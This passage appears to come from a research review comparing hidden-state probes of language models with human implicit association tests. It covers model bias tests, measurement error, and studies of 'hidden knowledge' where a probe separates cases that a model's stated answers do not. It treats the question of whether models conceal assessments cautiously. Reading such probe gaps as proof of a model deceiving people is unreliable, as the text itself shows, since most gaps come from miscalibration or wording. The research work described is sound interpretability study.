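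Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking about a state disturbs it. A question about the length of the last reply also shifted the scores by 3.1 standard deviations, so the effect is not specific to questions about feelings. A hidden state reflects the text that the model has just processed, and any new question changes that text. The probe scores match the ratings more closely after the question, but the same computation produces both at that point, so the probe may partly be picking up the digit that the model is about to write.

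The ratings were not specific either. Even after the question, a rating was most strongly related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Models' ratings of themselves were related almost as strongly to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant". In a separate experiment, adding a probe's direction to the hidden states usually moved the rating as expected, so the ratings are connected to what the probes measure.

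Larger models' ratings did not match the earlier probe scores any better, but Martorell and Bianchi tested no model above 27 billion parameters, and they used one wording per state and compressed versions of the models. They also treat the probe as the standard for judging the ratings. If the probes measured the mood of the text and not a state of the model, a weak match would be less informative about whether models can report their states. But Martorell and Bianchi point out that a rating that fails to track even the mood of the model's last reply is still a poor measure.

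On this evidence, the complaint that self-reports are unreliable is stronger for models than for people. Hahn's participants predicted patterns in their own IAT scores fairly well, while these models' ratings barely followed their earlier probe scores. Ordinary training also does not directly supervise hidden states, though whether it leaves a moral assessment unchanged is an open question for any given model. But the evidence contradicts the hope that a probe gives a reading free of the question's influence. In this respect a probe resembles an IAT, whose scores change with the setting.

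It therefore matters where in the text a researcher applies a moral probe. Martorell and Bianchi did not study moral judgments, and a model has nothing to judge until it has read about Maya's lie. But a researcher could read the hidden states at the end of the story or, as Jang and colleagues do in their own tasks, after the question that asks for an answer. If the two readings disagree, the researcher must choose between them before comparing either with the stated verdict.

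## Is a probe the counterpart of an implicit association test?

In this analogy, a probe is a language model's version of the IAT, but it reads the model's hidden states and can be applied before the model answers, whereas an IAT score is calculated from behaviour, specifically the speed and accuracy of key presses.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) sorts research methods using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Ku and colleagues place human reaction times and error patterns at the level of procedure, along with tests that look for associations in a model's answers. They place brain scans and methods that examine a model's internal activity at the level of physical parts. Under this scheme, a probe corresponds to decoding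 from brain scans rather than to the IAT, whose counterpart is an indirect test that a model answers in text.

### Probes and brain scans

Neuroscientists train classifiers on brain scans in much the same way as researchers train probes on hidden states. For instance, a classifier trained on labelled scans of people looking at faces or houses can predict from a new scan which the person was looking at. An IAT is scored with a fixed formula, so it doesn't need to be trained on examples of people whose attitudes are already known.

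In 2006, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack described a risk in inferring mental states from brain activity. In an ordinary experiment, researchers induce a known mental state, such as fear, and find that some brain region becomes active. In a reverse inference, they see activity in that region during another task and conclude that the participants were afraid. This conclusion is stronger the more rarely the region is active without fear.

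Suppose the region is active in 80% of scans of frightened people and 40% of scans of other people. If 50 of 100 people are frightened, 40 of them will show the activity, and so will 20 of the others. Seeing the activity then raises the probability of fear from 50% to 40/60, or 67%. If only 10 of the 100 are frightened, 8 of them and 36 of the others will show it, and the probability is only 8/44, or 18%.

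Reading "wrong" from a probe on Maya's lie is also a reverse inference. The probe's builder knows that hidden states for wrongful acts usually score high. How strongly a high score indicates a wrongful act depends on how often other things, such as any mention of deceit, also produce one, and on how common wrongful acts are among the stories. A classifier that uses a whole pattern of activity can be more selective than a single brain region, but its builder knows the error rates only for cases like those in the test set.

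Researchers have much better data on models than on brains. Brain activity is usually measured with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, a signal that changes over seconds and reflects many thousands of cells at once. With an open model, a researcher can read the exact value of every number in every hidden state, repeat a question from an identical starting point, and alter those states to see what changes.

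An IAT also gives one score per person on a topic, while a probe gives one score per text. Psychologists usually correlate IAT scores with questionnaire answers across people, whereas researchers usually correlate probe scores with stated verdicts across cases within one model. A low correlation across people is therefore no reason to expect a low one across a model's cases.

### The word association test for models

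Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the IAT so that a model can take it in text. Their prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words and asks it to write one of two names or group labels after each. For example, the model might have to write "Julia" or "Ben" after words about weddings and offices. The score is

bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

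A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, 0 means no overall tendency, and −1 means every choice went against it. In one run, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl" and seven "boy". Five of the "girl" subjects were in the arts and humanities, and five of the "boy" subjects were in science, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another run, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

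Bai and colleagues ran 33,600 prompts on eight models, all now several generations old, and found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Larger models tended to score higher. A later medical study, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026), reports a similar pattern. The average score over 12,000 runs was 0.38; the small Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22 and DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47.

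GPT-4 looked nearly unbiased on direct tests. When a question about social groups did not contain enough information for an answer, its response correctly indicated this 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues therefore describe such models as explicitly unbiased but implicitly biased, like people who sincerely support equality and still show a bias on an IAT. But they warn against comparing the scores directly, because the IAT measures reaction times and their test measures word choices.

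### From associations to decisions

A word association matters more if it goes with unfair treatment. In Bai and colleagues' decision test, a model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns them to two roles. In one version, Julia and Ben are a married couple running a workshop on weddings and another on management, and the model suggests who should lead each. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people.

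Across the eight models, decisions were biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than word associations. Models refused about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word lists. GPT-4 showed less bias when Bai and colleagues asked it about one person at a time instead of having it compare two. In those single-person prompts, it endorsed science for female students 91% of the time and humanities 100%.

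When GPT-4 did the association and decision tasks in a single prompt, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.68. If the probability of a biased decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% (2.68/3.68) at a score of 1.

The single prompt makes this result hard to interpret. Bai and colleagues used it because they needed to pair each association score with a decision, much as a psychologist pairs two scores from one person. But a model's next word depends on all the text before it. Once GPT-4 has written "Ben" next to "management", that text may itself make Ben more likely to be chosen for the management workshop. The decisions also closely matched the word lists in content, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how well the result applies to realistic decisions. The experiment shows that associations and decisions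 go together within one conversation, but not whether a word test in one session predicts a decision in another.

### Measuring effort and errors

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) object that word choices show the outcome of a model's processing but not how much work it took. They used reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and counted the tokens in those steps as a substitute for reaction time.

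Each prompt listed the words for four categories, such as men, women, career and family. It then gave a rule, such as always pairing men with career and women with family, and asked the model to categorize a name such as "Steve". The other condition reversed the rule. Because the rule fixes the correct answer in both conditions, the score depends on how many more tokens the model uses when the rule goes against the stereotype. This design is closer to the IAT than free word choice is.

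OpenAI's o3-mini used about 53% more reasoning tokens under the counter-stereotypical rules, and the difference was significant on nine of ten tests. Three other models mostly showed the same pattern. On all six tests about race and gender, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. It mentioned the IAT by name in about 16% of its reasoning, but Lee and Lai found that recognizing the test did not explain the reversal.

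Refusals complicated the measure further because models wrote more when they refused. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came under counter-stereotypical rules, while about 84% of Claude's came under stereotypical ones. Lee and Lai excluded refusals from their main analysis so that their extra length would not distort the scores.

They also point out that people taking the IAT must sort as fast as they can, whereas the models could use as many tokens as they needed. The IAT uses speed pressure to limit deliberation, while counting reasoning tokens measures how long a model deliberates without that pressure.

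Errors could also substitute for reaction time. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) showed models one word at a time and asked them to choose between two pairings, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". They first estimated how often a model gave a valid answer, then compared its accuracy under stereotypical and reversed pairings using only valid answers, so that refusals didn't count as mistakes.

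| Model | Accuracy lost under reversed career–family pairings | Accuracy lost under reversed science–arts pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 points | 0.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |

Each condition had only 80 words, so even the largest effect was about seven extra mistakes. The two GPT-5 effects were too small to distinguish from zero. One Claude model showed the usual IAT pattern in its errors, while an earlier one showed the reverse in its reasoning tokens. These results do not contradict each other, because the model versions and tasks differ. However, researchers have not settled on an equivalent of reaction time for models.

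### What happens when a model can reason first

If the word association test measured something automatic, extra reasoning should not help a model avoid bias on it. Apsel and Jones (2026) gave Bai and colleagues' test to four model families, with and without reasoning, in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. They used 15 stereotypes and 50 runs for each.

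Reasoning reduced the average bias score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. In the GPT family, the score was 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which answers without reasoning, and 0.13 for o3, which reasons by default, but this comparison changes the model as well as the reasoning. Reasoning did not significantly change the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.52 without it, 0.49 with it) or Llama 3.3 70B (0.46 in both cases). Llama has no built-in reasoning mode, so Apsel and Jones told it to think step by step.

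They then tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. Some words have a neutral meaning but usually appear near positive or negative words. For example, "cause" often occurs near words like "damage", and "restore" near words like "peace". Taken together, the four families linked such neutral words with positive or negative ones in the expected direction. Reasoning did not significantly change this, although it reduced social bias in two of the families.

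Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values that developers trained into the model, and that these values cover stereotypes but not the words that "cause" tends to appear with. They add that a reasoning model may really be less biased or may only do better on this particular test. Either way, some models' scores depend on how much they can deliberate, which the IAT's time pressure is meant to limit.

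### What happens when people take the models' test

Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) checked the comparison in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* by giving people the test designed for models. Straattaal is a Dutch street language with words from Sranan, Moroccan heritage languages and elsewhere, such as "doekoe" for money. In a standard IAT, 83 people strongly associated its words with names like Mohamed and Samira (average D = 0.99). They made the same association when they rated Straattaal directly, but the correlation between the two measures was only 0.19 and not statistically significant.

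Another 40 people took the word association test. They saw six Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents, and for each word chose between a name associated with a migration background and one without. Their average score was 0.84. In 100 of 160 completed tests, every choice followed the stereotype. Naming the language varieties and social groups in the instructions made no difference.

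Such uniform answers suggest that people noticed the two kinds of word and applied one rule to the whole list. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that the test mainly measures explicit attitudes indirectly, and that "indirect" describes it better than "implicit". The test contains no direct question about whether Straattaal belongs to migrants, but people can easily infer that question and answer it deliberately.

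The topic may have made the scores unusually high. Straattaal developed among migrant communities, so matching "doekoe" with Mohamed may reflect knowledge of the language more than an opinion of its speakers. People might be more careful if they had to choose between "black" and "white" for a list of unpleasant words. But someone who balanced their answers for that reason would also be answering deliberately, so the test would still not measure automatic responses.

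The seven models that Oldenhof and colleagues tested also made the association, with average scores from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Naming the varieties and groups raised the models' scores, which it did not do in people. Even without those names, the models' word association scores correlated with their direct ratings at 0.58. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that both tasks may draw on the same learned associations, with no equivalent of the human distinction between automatic and deliberate processing.

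The contrast between 0.58 and 0.19 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The human figure is calculated across individuals who each took one IAT, while the model figure is calculated across averages over many prompts, for seven models under three sets of instructions. Averaging by itself tends to raise a correlation because it removes much of the random error.

These results limit how much the word association test can support the case for probes. When GPT-4 rejects a stereotype in one prompt and follows it in another, the difference is between two kinds of written answer. That is not automatically evidence of a gap between a probe's readout and the model's output.

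### Joining indirect behaviour to hidden states

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied the behaviour and hidden states of Llama 3 models. They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with aligned versions trained further to be helpful and safe. In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment reduced agreement with racist statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on word association prompts, it increased the share of answers linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral.

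When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model's score was only 38.5%. Sun and colleagues suspected that the model interpreted "black" and "white" as colours and so did not apply what it had learned about racism. If so, its score with those words may not reflect a prejudice that it has learned to hide from direct questions.

They tested this on the smaller 8-billion-parameter model. They saved its hidden states for "black" and "white" in a word association prompt and inserted them into a different prompt, which asked whether an unnamed word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, the inserted states raised the probability of "color" by about 19 percentage points more than that of "race", averaged across layers. In the base model, the difference was close to zero. Hidden states for racially distinctive names had the opposite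 effect in the aligned model, raising the probability of "race" by about 35 points more than that of "color".

The hidden states were therefore evidence of a difference in how the model understood the words, not of a concealed opinion about Black people. In further experiments, pushing the hidden states towards race reduced the bias, which supports Sun and colleagues' explanation. They still count the answers as biased, because a reader could reasonably take them to be about race. That standard is sensible for judging harm, but it does not show what attitude, if any, the model has.

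The study's main weakness is that its two parts used different models. The smaller aligned model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct prompts, so it did not combine fair direct answers with biased indirect ones. The explanation may also hold for the larger model, but Sun and colleagues did not make these measurements on it.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, asked more generally how much a model's answers reveal about its hidden states, using eight open models and 5,000 common nouns. In a forced-choice task, the model picked the two of 16 nouns most closely related to a given noun. In a free-association task, it wrote five words it associated with a given noun. Two nouns counted as similar in behaviour if the model linked them to the same words, and similar internally if their hidden states pointed in similar directions.

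Across pairs of nouns, the two kinds of similarity correlated at 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association, which means they shared about 18% and 3% of their variance. So answers in text carry some information about hidden states, but how much depends heavily on the task. Schiekiera and colleagues think forced choice works better because it makes a model compare every noun with all the others, while free associations are spread over a huge vocabulary and seldom overlap.

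The hidden states of the other models were a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.74. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted similarities for new words from those models and two older language tools, they explained 56.9% of the variance. Adding the model's own answers raised this to 58.7%. Most of what they could predict was common to language models in general. A moral probe might likewise reflect what most models learn about lying from similar text, and little that is specific to the model under study. Their experiment used single nouns and correlations, so it suggests this possibility for moral judgments but does not test it.

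Bai and colleagues compared the word association test with a bias score computed from the internal representations of a Llama 3 model. The two measures agreed when averaged over the prompts for each stereotype, but not prompt by prompt. Using a probe to overrule the verdict on Maya's lie would require prompt-by-prompt agreement, because the verdict is about a single case.

The table compares the IAT with each of its proposed counterparts.

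| Feature of the IAT | Word association test answered in text | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids asking for the attitude | Holds, although the purpose is often easy to see | Holds |
| Records behaviour | Holds | Fails: it reads hidden states, as a brain decoder reads scans |
| Puts respondents under time pressure | Fails: nothing hurries the model, and reasoning can change the score | Fails, although a researcher can take the reading before any written reasoning |
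| Uses a fixed scoring formula | Holds | Fails: the builder fits weights to labelled examples |
| Gives one score per respondent | Holds after averaging over prompts | Fails: it gives one score per text |

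## Does a gap between two measures show that something is hidden?

When a probe returns "wrong" for Maya's lie and the model answers "acceptable", the model may seem to have a view it doesn't express. Many psychologists drew a similar conclusion about people whose IAT scores and questionnaire answers disagreed.

Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues give five possible reasons for low correlations between implicit and explicit measures in *A meta-analysis on the correlation between the implicit association test* (2005). People may slant their answers, or they may have no introspective access to what the implicit test measures. In either case, the questionnaire would miss something real. But people may also retrieve different information from memory for the two tests, the tests may differ in method, or they may measure unrelated things. Across 126 studies, the average correlation between the Implicit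 Association Test (IAT) and self-reports was 0.24, or about 6% shared variance. We can't tell from that figure alone which of the reasons apply.

### How much can measurement error explain?

As noted earlier, random error in either test lowers the correlation between them:

observed r = true r × √(reliability A × reliability B)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, a perfect correlation between the things they measure will therefore appear as a correlation of 0.63. A researcher who ignored measurement error might then look for a second, hidden attitude to explain the remaining 60% of the variance.

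Measurement error only partly explains the low correlation between the IAT and questionnaires. In *What moderates implicit–explicit consistency?*, Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues (2005) put the IAT's usual internal consistency between 0.7 and 0.9. With 0.8 for the IAT and 0.9 for a questionnaire, two perfectly correlated attitudes would still show a correlation of √0.72, or about 0.85. IAT scores agree less well across separate occasions, but even the ceiling of 0.63 is far above the mean correlation of 0.24. For error to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.24, both tests would need reliabilities of about 0.24. Hofmann and colleagues also describe the 0.24 as a corrected mean, so applying the formula to it would correct for the same error twice.

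They report that, across 57 topics in a large dataset, the median correlation between the IAT and self-reports rose from 0.37 to 0.48 when researchers modelled the measurement error. Shared variance rose from 14% to 23%, a substantial gain that still leaves most of the variance unshared. Evaluative priming is different because its internal consistency is often close to zero. If a priming score fails to correlate with a questionnaire, we may learn nothing about the attitude.

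Measurement error can even make implicit measures look unrelated to each other. Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji (2001), in *Implicit Attitude Measures*, gave 93 students an IAT, a version of the IAT with a strict time limit, and an evaluative priming task. All three used the same faces and words to measure attitudes to Black and white people. The students took each test four times, at two-week intervals. The correlations among the implicit scores averaged only 0.19, but the three measures were substantially correlated once Cunningham and colleagues separated the consistent part of the scores from the error. The low correlations therefore did not show that each test had found a different hidden attitude.

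The formula also applies to models, with cases in place of people. Suppose retraining a probe on new vignettes gives scores that correlate at 0.6 with the original scores, and rewording the moral question gives logit margins that correlate at 0.7 with the original margins. Even if the probe and the margin tracked exactly the same assessment, the correlation between them would be only √0.42, or about 0.65.

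Systematic error needs a different remedy, because it repeats from trial to trial, which can raise a test's reliability. Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, describe a shortcut called recoding. When flowers share a key with pleasant words, a respondent can ignore the flower–insect rule and sort good things from bad. When insects share the key with pleasant words, the shortcut fails and the respondent has to apply both rules. Recoding can also use features other than good and bad, such as how familiar the words are, and it can produce an IAT effect without any association between the categories. People differ in how much they recode, so two people with the same attitude can get different D scores. If their questionnaires agree and their IATs don't, the gap may reflect how they sorted the items.

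### Do the two tests ask the same thing?

*Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?* (Payne, Burkley and Stokes, 2008) uses an example from earlier research to explain why tests need to match. A person's attitude to good health only weakly predicts how often they jog, while their attitude to jogging is a better predictor. A typical questionnaire on race asks for opinions about social policy on a numerical scale, and a typical implicit test shows faces or single words and times a key press. These differences are unrelated to whether an attitude is conscious or automatic, but they could still lower the correlation between the tests. Payne and colleagues call the similarity of two tests in such respects their structural fit.

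To vary it, they used the affect misattribution procedure with faces as primes. In the usual, indirect version, participants rated the Chinese character and tried not to let the face influence them. In the direct version, participants saw the same kind of sequence and used the same four-point scale, but rated the face and ignored the character. The two versions therefore differ mainly in whether people intend to express a feeling about the face. In the first study, 75 students completed both versions and two questionnaires about attitudes to Black people.

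| Pair of tests | Do both ask directly? | Do the formats match? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two questionnaires | Yes | Yes | 0.68 |
| Direct and indirect face ratings | No | Yes | 0.64 |
| Direct face ratings and each questionnaire | Yes | No | 0.25 and 0.26 |
| Indirect face ratings and each questionnaire | No | No | 0.25 and 0.24 |

The direct face ratings agreed with the questionnaires no better than the indirect ratings did, even though the direct ratings and the questionnaires are both self-reports. This suggests that the low correlations did not come from the difference between implicit and explicit attitudes. A correlation of 0.25 between two self-reports is not a reason to think that one of them reveals a hidden attitude.

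Measurement error can't account for this pattern. The reliabilities in the study were 0.69 for the indirect ratings, 0.71 for the direct ones, and 0.80 and 0.90 for the questionnaires. Correcting for error raises the correlation between the two kinds of face rating from 0.64 to about 0.91, but the correlations between the direct ratings and the questionnaires rise only to about 0.33.

The second study, with 48 students, varied the fit in smaller steps. When the indirect test used faces, its correlations with explicit tests ranged from 0.21 for a policy questionnaire to 0.48 for direct ratings of the same faces. When it used group labels such as "African Americans", they ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, and the highest was again for direct ratings of the same labels. Payne and colleagues had ranked the ten pairs of tests by similarity in advance, and the more similar pairs almost always had higher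 correlations (a rank correlation of 0.90).

Matching the tests could inflate the correlation between them, because people may use the same scale in the same way on both. In the third study, 66 students rated faces and pictures of beer and water. Direct and indirect ratings correlated at 0.44 for race and 0.41 for drinks. A shared habit of using the scale should also have produced positive correlations between race and drinks, but those were all close to zero or slightly negative, and none was significant. After correction for measurement error, the correlation for race is about 0.58, well below the first study's 0.91, so these small samples leave a lot of uncertainty about how closely direct and indirect measures of racial attitudes agree.

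Research on the IAT supports the same conclusion. Hofmann and colleagues report that IAT scores correlate more strongly with simple ratings of the groups than with complex questionnaires, and more strongly with self-reports that compare two groups than with ratings of one group alone. Correlations also varied across the 57 topics, from −0.05 for attitudes to men and women to 0.70 for attitudes to abortion, and a separate study of attitudes to George W. Bush and Al Gore found 0.86. Early research concentrated on racial attitudes among university students, which made the two kinds of measure seem less related than they generally are.

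### Does the gap widen when people have a reason to hide?

Matched tests make concealment easier to study because a researcher can change only the pressure on people to hide their views. Payne and colleagues did this with 71 students in their fourth study. Half read that their honest opinions were welcome even if they were not "politically correct", and the other half read that they should watch for racial bias in themselves. Direct and indirect face ratings correlated at 0.71 in the low-pressure group and 0.31 in the high-pressure group. Under high pressure, both people who favoured white faces and people who favoured Black faces moved their direct ratings closer to equal.

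A much larger replication did not support this result, which would otherwise be good evidence that part of the gap comes from editing. In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Andrighetto and colleagues (2020) repeated the study with 1,103 people at eight universities in the United States and Italy. The pressure made no reliable difference overall. In the American samples the effect was reversed, with correlations of 0.47 under low pressure and 0.58 under high pressure. An earlier replication in Italy had found a weaker version of the original effect, with correlations of 0.63 under low pressure and 0.40 under high pressure.

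Ebersole and colleagues think the instructions may not have created the intended pressure, possibly because attitudes to race in the United States had changed since 2006. If so, the replication doesn't show whether real pressure widens the gap. The matched tests again correlated well, which is consistent with the claim about structural fit. But matching the tests does not make implicit and explicit attitudes identical. Their average correlation on matched tests in the original studies was 0.53, which leaves about 72% of the variance unshared, and some of that could be concealed attitude.

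### Hidden knowledge in language models

For a model, a well-matched comparison uses the same case, the same question and the same possible answers for the internal and external measures. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed such a comparison for factual questions. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some score ranks possible answers:

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

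An external score may use only the probabilities the model assigns to words, while an internal score may also use the model's hidden states. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The answer is the bus maker Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" counted as correct, and four answers such as "BMW" and "Stellantis" counted as incorrect, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to write them put the correct answer first in three pairs. Ranking them by the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether each was correct did so in five pairs, and a probe on the hidden states did so in all eight.

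Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model grade them. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question, by an average of 40% in relative terms. If the external score ranked half the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

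A badly placed cutoff between "true" and "false" can't explain these results, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. But the size of the gap depends on which external scores a researcher tries. Gekhman and colleagues report three, and asking the model to check an answer always ranked the candidates better than using the model's probability of writing that answer. This check is also why Llama's gap is so small. So some of the knowledge missing from one kind of output appears in another, and a better question might narrow the gap further. Unlike the external scores, the probe also learned from answers labelled correct or incorrect, which gave it an advantage.

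### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced a gap to its source in a model that seemed unable to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, 1,200 logic problems. Each contained premises and a conclusion, and the model had to answer "YES or NO" to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped nouns. The model answered YES to all 1,200 problems, so it was right on exactly half of them.

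A probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The problems came from 30 logical structures, and Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training data. So far, the model seems to compute the right answer but not give it.

The logit margin of YES over NO, which requires no probe or training, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The margin was almost always larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive for invalid ones too. A model limited to two answers gives YES whenever the margin is above zero, and here the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The information about validity was present in the output logits and was lost only when the software turned the margin into a word.

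If chance is 0.5, the margin's score is about five sixths of the way from chance to the probe's score, so most of the gap can be explained without looking inside the model. Villuri and colleagues moved the border from zero to about 2.93, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. They used 29 structures to choose the value and the remaining one to test it. Placing the border at the median margin worked just as well and requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

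Showing the model four solved problems before each question had nearly the same effect. Accuracy rose to about 81%, and the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The order of the margins stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.79, so the examples seem to have worked mainly by centering the margins near zero. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy further, to 90%.

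Larger models in the same family had less to repair:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted border | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Written accuracy drops at 8 billion parameters because the model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies. A researcher who counted these replies as errors and compared the model's written accuracy with a probe's would find a gap that came from the reply format.

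Wording also moved the margins. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of five models, three phrasings, several pairs of meaningful answer words and two orders of the options. Accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the margin's ability to rank the conclusions changed much less. In another 30 combinations, the models answered with arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. The model had evidently separated the conclusions but matched them to the wrong letters, and moving the border can't fix that error. The same reversal could occur with moral questions that ask for "A" or "B".

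The smallest model's average margin was already 2.6 standard deviations above zero before any preference training, so that training did not cause its bias towards YES. This result also bears on the idea that training a model to give pleasing answers makes its answers differ from its internal assessment.

### Telling the kinds of gap apart

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers carry no information about the right verdict.

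| Situation | Logit margin | Probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Separates the cases | Separates the cases | Moving the border |
| Concealment | Near chance | Separates the cases | Using the hidden states |
| Absence | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing, since no verdict is there to recover |

The always-YES model was mostly miscalibrated. The probe's remaining advantage over the model's margin, 0.076 in AUROC, counts as concealment. This advantage shrank to 0.010 and 0.008 in the larger models. "Concealment" here means only that the direction the model uses for its answer misses information elsewhere in its hidden states, not that the model is trying to deceive anyone.

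A second task checked that the method can also find nothing. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is right. Every wrong position was the right one for some other problem, so the position alone gave no clue. On paths of four to six steps, the smallest model's margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to chance (0.5). On paths of two or three steps, the margin had 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's lead of 0.118 is larger than in the logic task, so the concealed part is not always small.

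The logic task gave less clear evidence, because a false conclusion can sound odd even without its premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817. On conclusions with two roles swapped, it scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The probe therefore detected both how plausible a conclusion sounded and whether it followed from the premises.

They also studied the more common design, in which a model writes an answer freely and a probe predicts whether it is correct. As a baseline, they predicted correctness from ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict marking, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. Wrong answers were often visibly incomplete, so a probe that performs well in this design may be detecting unfinished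 text. This may not apply to the study by Gekhman and colleagues, where the answers were short names, but it shows why a probe's score means little without a comparison to the visible text.

### The same problem with moral verdicts

A model can call every act acceptable and still separate permissible acts from wrong ones. Imagine that it judges six acts, three that people agree are permissible and three that they agree are wrong. These are its logit margins in favour of "acceptable":

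| Permissible acts | Wrong acts |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 3.1 | 1.5 |

All six margins are above zero, so the model answers "acceptable" six times. But every permissible act has a higher margin than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. A border at 2.75, halfway between the lowest permissible margin (3.1) and the highest wrong one (2.4), separates the two groups. The average margin is also 2.75, and the standard deviation is about 0.90, so the average is about three standard deviations above zero. This is a milder case of the always-YES model.

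A probe that returned "wrong" for the last three acts would disagree with three stated verdicts, but it would add nothing to what the margins already show. Maya's lie had a margin of 1.2, lower than any in the table. If the same model had produced both that margin and the table, its outputs would already place her lie among the wrong acts, so the probe's reading would be expected.

The example also shows why comparing a probe with the model's verdict on a single case can mislead. The probe's cutoff comes from the vignettes its builder labelled, while the model's comes from its training and the wording of the question. The probe and the model can rank all the acts in the same order and still classify every act between their cutoffs differently.

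Moving the border is easier to defend in logic, where a conclusion either follows or doesn't. Moral cases often have no agreed right answer, and a high border for calling something wrong may be a lenient standard rather than a fault. Both the value of 2.75 and the probe's zero point came from people's labels. Shifting the border makes the model's answers match those labels better, but doesn't show that the model "really" thought the last three acts were wrong. Villuri and colleagues tested only artificial tasks in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is still unknown how often moral gaps come from a misplaced border.

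### What would still count as concealment?

Suppose the same six margins were distributed differently, with 4.0, 2.4 and 1.9 for the permissible acts and 3.6, 3.1 and 1.5 for the wrong ones. The margin would then rank only five of the nine pairs correctly, and no cutoff would classify more than four of the six acts correctly. If a probe still separated permissible from wrong acts in many more cases like these, including kinds of act it was not trained on, the hidden states would contain a distinction that did not appear in the answers.

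A researcher would have to rule out simpler explanations before calling that gap concealment. The distinction should remain absent from the margin when the researcher rewords the question and changes the answer words, and the margin should not simply show the distinction in reverse. The probe should also outperform a baseline built from the visible text, since descriptions of wrong acts may contain words like "lied" or "stole". Even then, the gap would show only that the information was available inside the model and did not reach the answer.

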